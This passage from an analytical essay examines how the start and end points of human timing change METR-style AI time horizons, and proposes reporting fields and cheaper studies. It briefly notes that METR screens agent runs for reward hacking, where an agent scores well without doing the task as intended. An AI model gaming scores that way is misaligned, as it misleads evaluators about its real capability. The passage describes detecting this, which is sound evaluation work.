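| Leaving random errors uncorrected | Correcting them might shorten the newest horizons by about 30% | Too fast at the end of the trend | Simulation, very uncertain |
| Paying people for speed | Shortens tasks if people skip checks | None, if checking takes a constant share | Conjecture |
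| Stopping at automatic tests | Lengthens horizons, up to about sevenfold | Possibly too fast | Level measured; growth inconclusive |
| Leaving out rework after review | Shortens task times | Too slow, if long tasks need more rework | Conjecture |

The power law doesn't cover the choice to count a task as finished when it passes automatic tests. The other choices mostly change the human times rather than the agents' results, but a stricter finish turns some of the agents' successes into failures. In METR's 2026 review study, horizons grew about 12-fold from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 when tests decided whether the work passed, and about fourfold when maintainers decided. METR doesn't draw a conclusion about growth from this, and the comparison is very rough because METR reports the shortest horizons only to the nearest minute.

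The effects on human times multiply, so their departures from an exponent of 1 add up. If, over part of the scale, timing outsiders adds 0.35 to the exponent and using stronger people for harder tasks subtracts 0.15, the combined exponent is 1.20. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then be 4.3 months if the tasks were timed with insiders of constant skill. Two large biases can therefore nearly cancel if they have opposite signs, and several small biases in the same direction can add up to more than one large bias.

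For models that can do a week of work, only the biases on long tasks still matter much. Dropping failures and using stronger people would hide some of the growth, while random errors and time spent waiting for machines would exaggerate it. Context has the largest measured effect, but it is unknown whether it would hide or exaggerate growth on week-long tasks.

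## What a more faithful definition would specify

Suppose a programmer who has never seen a project fixes one bug in it, and someone notes how long each stage takes.

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reading the brief | 10 |
| Setting up the software | 20 |
| Learning the code | 90 |
| Writing the fix | 40 |
| Checking it before submission | 15 |
| Review by a maintainer | 10 |
| Rework after the review | 25 |

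Depending on the boundary, this is a task of 40, 55, 175 or 210 minutes.

| Task time | What the clock covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | Writing the fix | How much work could a tool save if it only wrote the code? |
| 55 minutes | Writing and checking | Roughly how long would the fix take someone who already knew the project? |
| 175 minutes | Everything up to submission | How long does a new contractor need to hand in a fix? |
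| 210 minutes | Everything up to acceptance | How much human work goes in before the project can use the fix? |

If an agent succeeds on half of all jobs like this one, its time horizon could be anywhere from 40 minutes to three and a half hours. The two ends are 2.4 doublings apart, or almost nine months of progress at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's rule for HCAST would give 175 minutes.

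The 55 minutes are a rough guess at an insider's time. An insider also has to read the brief, but may write the fix much faster. METR's maintainers needed five minutes for issues that took contractors 69 to 93 minutes, and the contractors probably didn't spend all the extra time learning. The 210 minutes combine 200 minutes of the programmer's work and 10 of the reviewer's. If the review happens the next day, the calendar time is longer.

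### What a report would have to state

Nguyen and Fithian give a formal definition of the time horizon. Every task has a human time T, and p(t) is an AI's average success rate on tasks with T = t. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p(t) equals one half. The definition takes T as given, so it works with any of the four clocks. Adding the boundary b makes the choice visible:

p_b(t) = E[Y_b | T_b = t].

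T_b is the time people need to reach boundary b, and Y_b is 1 if the AI's result reaches it and 0 if not. Both have to use the same b.

Suppose an agent's fixes pass the tests on 50% of jobs like the one above, and maintainers accept 30% of its fixes. The simplified curve p = h / (h + t) gives a horizon of h = t × p / (1 − p). If success means passing the tests and t is the time to submission, the horizon is 175 minutes. If success means acceptance and t is the time to acceptance, the horizon is 210 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 90 minutes. Combining the tests with the longer time gives 210 minutes, and combining acceptance with the shorter time gives 75, but neither of these last two figures compares the agent with people who did the same work.

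Even the 90-minute figure is a little unfair to the agent, because the human time includes a round of comments and corrections, which the agent didn't get. If the agent got the reviewer's comments too and its acceptance rate rose to 40%, its horizon for accepted work would be 140 minutes.

A report that gives the bug fix a task time of 175 minutes would therefore need entries like these.

| Item | Entry for the bug fix |
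|---|---|
| Unit of work | One fix, with no parts that two people could do independently |
| Start event | The person opens the brief |
| Setup | 20 minutes of installing software count; learning the test platform doesn't |
| Context | Person and agent both get the brief and the code, but no project history |
| Kind of time | Active hours, without breaks or waiting |
| Quality bar | The fix passes the project's tests |
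| End event | The person submits the fix |
| Failures | Two of five people gave up, after 60 and 240 minutes; the average leaves them out |
| Source of the time | Geometric mean of three timed successes |

The context entry should also record whether people were allowed to use AI. Kwa and colleagues discarded HCAST attempts that used forbidden AI tools, while RE-Bench allowed such tools. This matters more now that many developers are reluctant to work without AI. A time measured in 2026 may not be comparable with one from 2024, even if the written rules were the same.

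The quality bar can include human judgment even when a program scores the runs. METR checks its agents' runs for reward hacking, getting a good score without doing the task as intended. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to change the score. Whatever rule they apply is part of the definition of success.

The type of average matters too. According to METR's January 2026 note, using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen average times by about 25%. An employer budgeting for a hundred fixes needs the arithmetic mean, because the total cost depends on the slow attempts as well as the fast ones. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean to rate difficulty because it predicted the models' performance better.

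Publishing how long each failed attempt lasted would let other researchers test different ways of handling failures, including survival analysis. This would take almost no extra work, since METR already has the times.

### What existing standards ask for

Most benchmarks come with far less information than this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, checked about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks. Only GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, gave clear human completion times for each difficulty level. The original papers for SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, three of the most widely used benchmarks, gave no human times.

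*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit. Time matters less here than in METR's work because most of these benchmarks measure accuracy. But human accuracy is hard to interpret without the time limit, since people given ten seconds for a question will probably do worse than people given ten minutes.

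Some guidelines do cover human baselines. *BetterBench* (2024), which scores the quality of benchmarks, gives a benchmark 10 points for reporting a human result and 15 if it also explains how it obtained that result. A benchmark could get all 15 points without stating when it started timing the people.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, goes further. It requires developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, how much time they were allowed, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why. The requirement to report differences is the most useful one for time horizons, because it would cover cases where a maintainer remembers the project's history and the agent doesn't. Reporting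 the time allowed is enough when a test's result is a score, but when the result is itself a time, readers also need to know which events marked the start and end.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools, which METR generally does already. The paper also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample wouldn't work for timing a bug fix, because most of those adults couldn't fix the bug, and a failed attempt has no completion time. Timing a task requires people with the relevant skill, and the report has to describe that skill.

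Industrial engineers have dealt with start and stop points since the 1880s, when Frederick Taylor began timing workers at a steelworks in Philadelphia. In a time study, an observer splits a job into elements and defines a visible event, called a break point, that ends one element and begins the next. The observer times several repetitions, judges the worker's pace against a normal pace, and adds an allowance for rest and unavoidable delays:

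standard time = observed time × pace rating × (1 + allowance).

If the programmer in the example works 20% faster than normal, the rating is 1.2. With an allowance of 15%, the 55 minutes of writing and checking become 55 × 1.2 × 1.15 = 76 minutes.

METR does not apply a pace rating to its task times, although Kwa acknowledges in the January note that top engineers would be faster than the baseliners. The allowance matters when converting task times into weeks, because the 167-hour working month counts paid time, including breaks and meetings. If a task time counts only active hours, a 40-hour task with a 15% allowance takes 46 paid hours, more than a normal working week.

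Factories also track machine setup time separately from the time to make each part, then divide the setup time by the number of parts in the batch. This is the same calculation as dividing onboarding time by the number of fixes.

Other parts of time study apply less well. It was designed for trained workers who repeat the same job, but a programmer who fixes the same bug again already knows the solution. Pace ratings are also judgments, and it's much harder to judge whether someone is thinking at a normal pace than whether they are loading a machine at one. Taylor and METR also share an incentive problem. Workers who knew that Taylor's results would set their pay had a reason to work slowly, and the playtester for one HCAST task earned more by reporting a longer time.

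### One boundary, several horizons or a distribution

The simplest remedy is to use the same start and end points for every task. The obvious choice is what METR already mostly does, which is to count an outsider's active time from opening the instructions to submitting work that passes. METR would have to retime the SWAA tasks or adjust their times, and tell everyone who estimates a task's time to imagine the same outsider.

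This takes little work, because if only the human times change, METR can refit its curves to the successes and failures it has already recorded, without running any model again. The drawback is that each boundary suits only one question. Someone who wants to know when AI could replace maintainers would still need to convert outsiders' hours to insiders' hours, and nobody has measured that conversion for long tasks.

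A second remedy is to publish several horizons with separate names, such as an outsider horizon, an insider horizon and an accepted-work horizon. This might prevent some arguments between people measuring different things. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style horizons are estimated by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's hours.

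Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research. That may be right, but different definitions could produce a gap of the same size. METR's contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers on short fixes, and automatic tests overstated one model's horizon about sevenfold compared with review by maintainers. Multiplying these factors gives 35, though the true figure is likely lower because the contractors' slowdown probably shrinks on longer tasks. A constant factor also can't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

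Each extra horizon requires different data. To measure the horizon for accepted work, someone has to review the results. Reviewing six runs on each of 40 tasks would take 40 hours per model at ten minutes a review, which is feasible if METR uses a sample of its tasks instead of the whole suite. Measuring the insider horizon requires people who know each project and agents that have its history.

It is also the hardest to extend back in time. Reviewers could grade old results if METR has kept them, but testing an old model with project history requires new runs, and developers withdraw old models. When Kwa and colleagues did their study, OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they used substitutes that OpenAI described as equivalent. An insider series would probably have to start with current models. METR could publish it next to the old one, as it kept the original chart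 available when it moved to TH1.1.

The third remedy keeps the definition but replaces each task time with a distribution. The predicted success rate on a task is then an average over its possible times:

p = ∫ σ(β(log h − log t)) f(t) dt,

where f(t) is the probability density of the task time. In its March 2026 note, METR estimated how wide such distributions should be. The standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is 0.78/√n for a task with n successful baselines and 1.05 for an estimated task.

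For a task rated at 175 minutes, this gives very different 80% ranges:

- with four successful baselines, from about 1.8 to 4.8 hours;
- with one successful baseline, from about 1.1 to 7.9 hours;
- with only an estimate, from about 46 minutes to 11 hours.

The standard calculation treats all three as exactly 175 minutes. Carrying the uncertainty through the calculation requires no new agent runs and works for old models too. ErnestScribbler has already done a version of this, and the confidence intervals were only slightly wider.

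But a distribution can't correct a bad definition. If the estimators imagine an insider, the distribution for the bug fix will center on 55 minutes instead of 175, whatever its width.

The three remedies are compatible, and combining them is probably the most practical option. METR could keep the outsider boundary for its main chart, include the uncertainty in the task times, and measure an accepted-work horizon on a sample of tasks. The insider horizon would be the most informative for questions about jobs, but it is the most expensive to measure and the least comparable with earlier results.

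Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons with a plot of each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time. Drawing this plot once for each clock would help in choosing a clock by showing which kind of human time best predicts where agents fail. A clock that predicts failure well is a good measure of difficulty, but it may still be the wrong one for estimating how much labor an agent saves.

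### Studies and their cost

Timing people is expensive. METR spent more than $150,000 on its original baselines, about $60 an hour, not counting the infrastructure for timing people or the bounty it paid for new tasks. Kwa writes in the January note that the team did the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result, because making tasks and timing people both cost so much. In the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors expects the group to switch to a different framework for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) before it has baselines for every task.

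The easiest study would use existing recordings. Kwa and colleagues reviewed only 50 of METR's recordings of baseliners. If METR has kept the rest, it could measure how much time baseliners spend on each stage of a task and how that varies with task length.

Work sampling, a method industrial engineers use, would avoid the need to watch every hour. An observer checks what a worker is doing at random moments. If the worker is reading instructions at 20% of those moments, reading takes up about 20% of the time. With 1,000 moments, the margin of error is about three percentage points, or somewhat more if many of them come from the same recordings. Sampling 1,000 moments in each of four ranges of task length would take 33 hours at half a minute per moment and cost about $2,000.

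The categories would need clear break points. Opening the instructions and submitting the work are easy to identify. Learning the code and writing the fix overlap, because people often write something, discover they have misunderstood the code, and go back to reading. One workable rule is that learning ends at the first edit that survives into the final version. This would misclassify some work, but two observers would usually agree on where the break falls.

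A study of acceptance could also be fairly cheap. Researchers could send maintainers 100 fixes, half written by people and half by agents, without saying which are which. The person or agent who wrote each fix would revise it in response to comments until the maintainer accepted it or gave up. If each fix needed 35 minutes of review and rework, as in the example, the total would be 58 hours, or about $3,500. Finding suitable reviewers would be harder than paying them, since METR's 2026 review study had only four active maintainers. The fixes should range from minutes to days of work, because it is unknown whether rework takes up a larger share of longer tasks.

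Retiming estimated tasks costs much more. TH1.1 has 26 tasks of eight hours or more whose times are estimates. Suppose they average 16 hours, METR wants two successful baselines for each, and half of all attempts fail after taking as long as the successful ones. Retiming them would take 1,664 hours and cost about $100,000, two-thirds of what METR spent on all its original baselines. With METR's figures for random error, this would detect a shared error in the estimates larger than about 1.6-fold. A smaller error, equivalent to up to 2.4 months of progress at the current pace, could go unnoticed.

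METR could retime fewer tasks, but it should choose them at random. It measured the accuracy of its estimates on tasks that had an estimate first and successful baselines later. That excludes every task nobody finished, and people may be worse at estimating those. To leave fewer tasks unfinished in a new round, METR should pay people to persist and let them work for more than eight hours.

The largest unknown is how the advantage of knowing a project changes with task length. An experiment like METR's November 2026 pilot on a fixed task could measure this if it randomly assigned people to different levels of knowledge about a project instead of different AI models.

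For example, 20 people could be paid to spend a week learning a project, while another 20 start without preparation. Everyone would then do a one-hour task and then a 40-hour task. If people vary as much as METR's baseliners, the study could estimate the ratio of the outsiders' slowdown on the short task to their slowdown on the long task to within a factor of about two. This would easily distinguish a constant 16-fold slowdown from one that almost vanishes on week-long work. It would also give the exponent for converting outsiders' hours into insiders' hours to within about 0.2, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would be uncertain by about 0.7 months after conversion. The study should cover several projects, because some are much harder to learn than others. Agents could do the same tasks with and without the project's documents at little extra cost.

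The human work would take 800 hours of learning, 40 hours on short tasks and 1,600 hours on week-long ones. At $60 an hour, that is about $146,000, nearly as much as METR's original set of baselines cost. If half the week-long attempts failed and METR had to repeat them, the cost would rise to about $242,000. Replacing the week-long tasks with eight-hour ones would cut the cost to about $70,000, but the results would then be little guide to week-long tasks, which the best models can now do.
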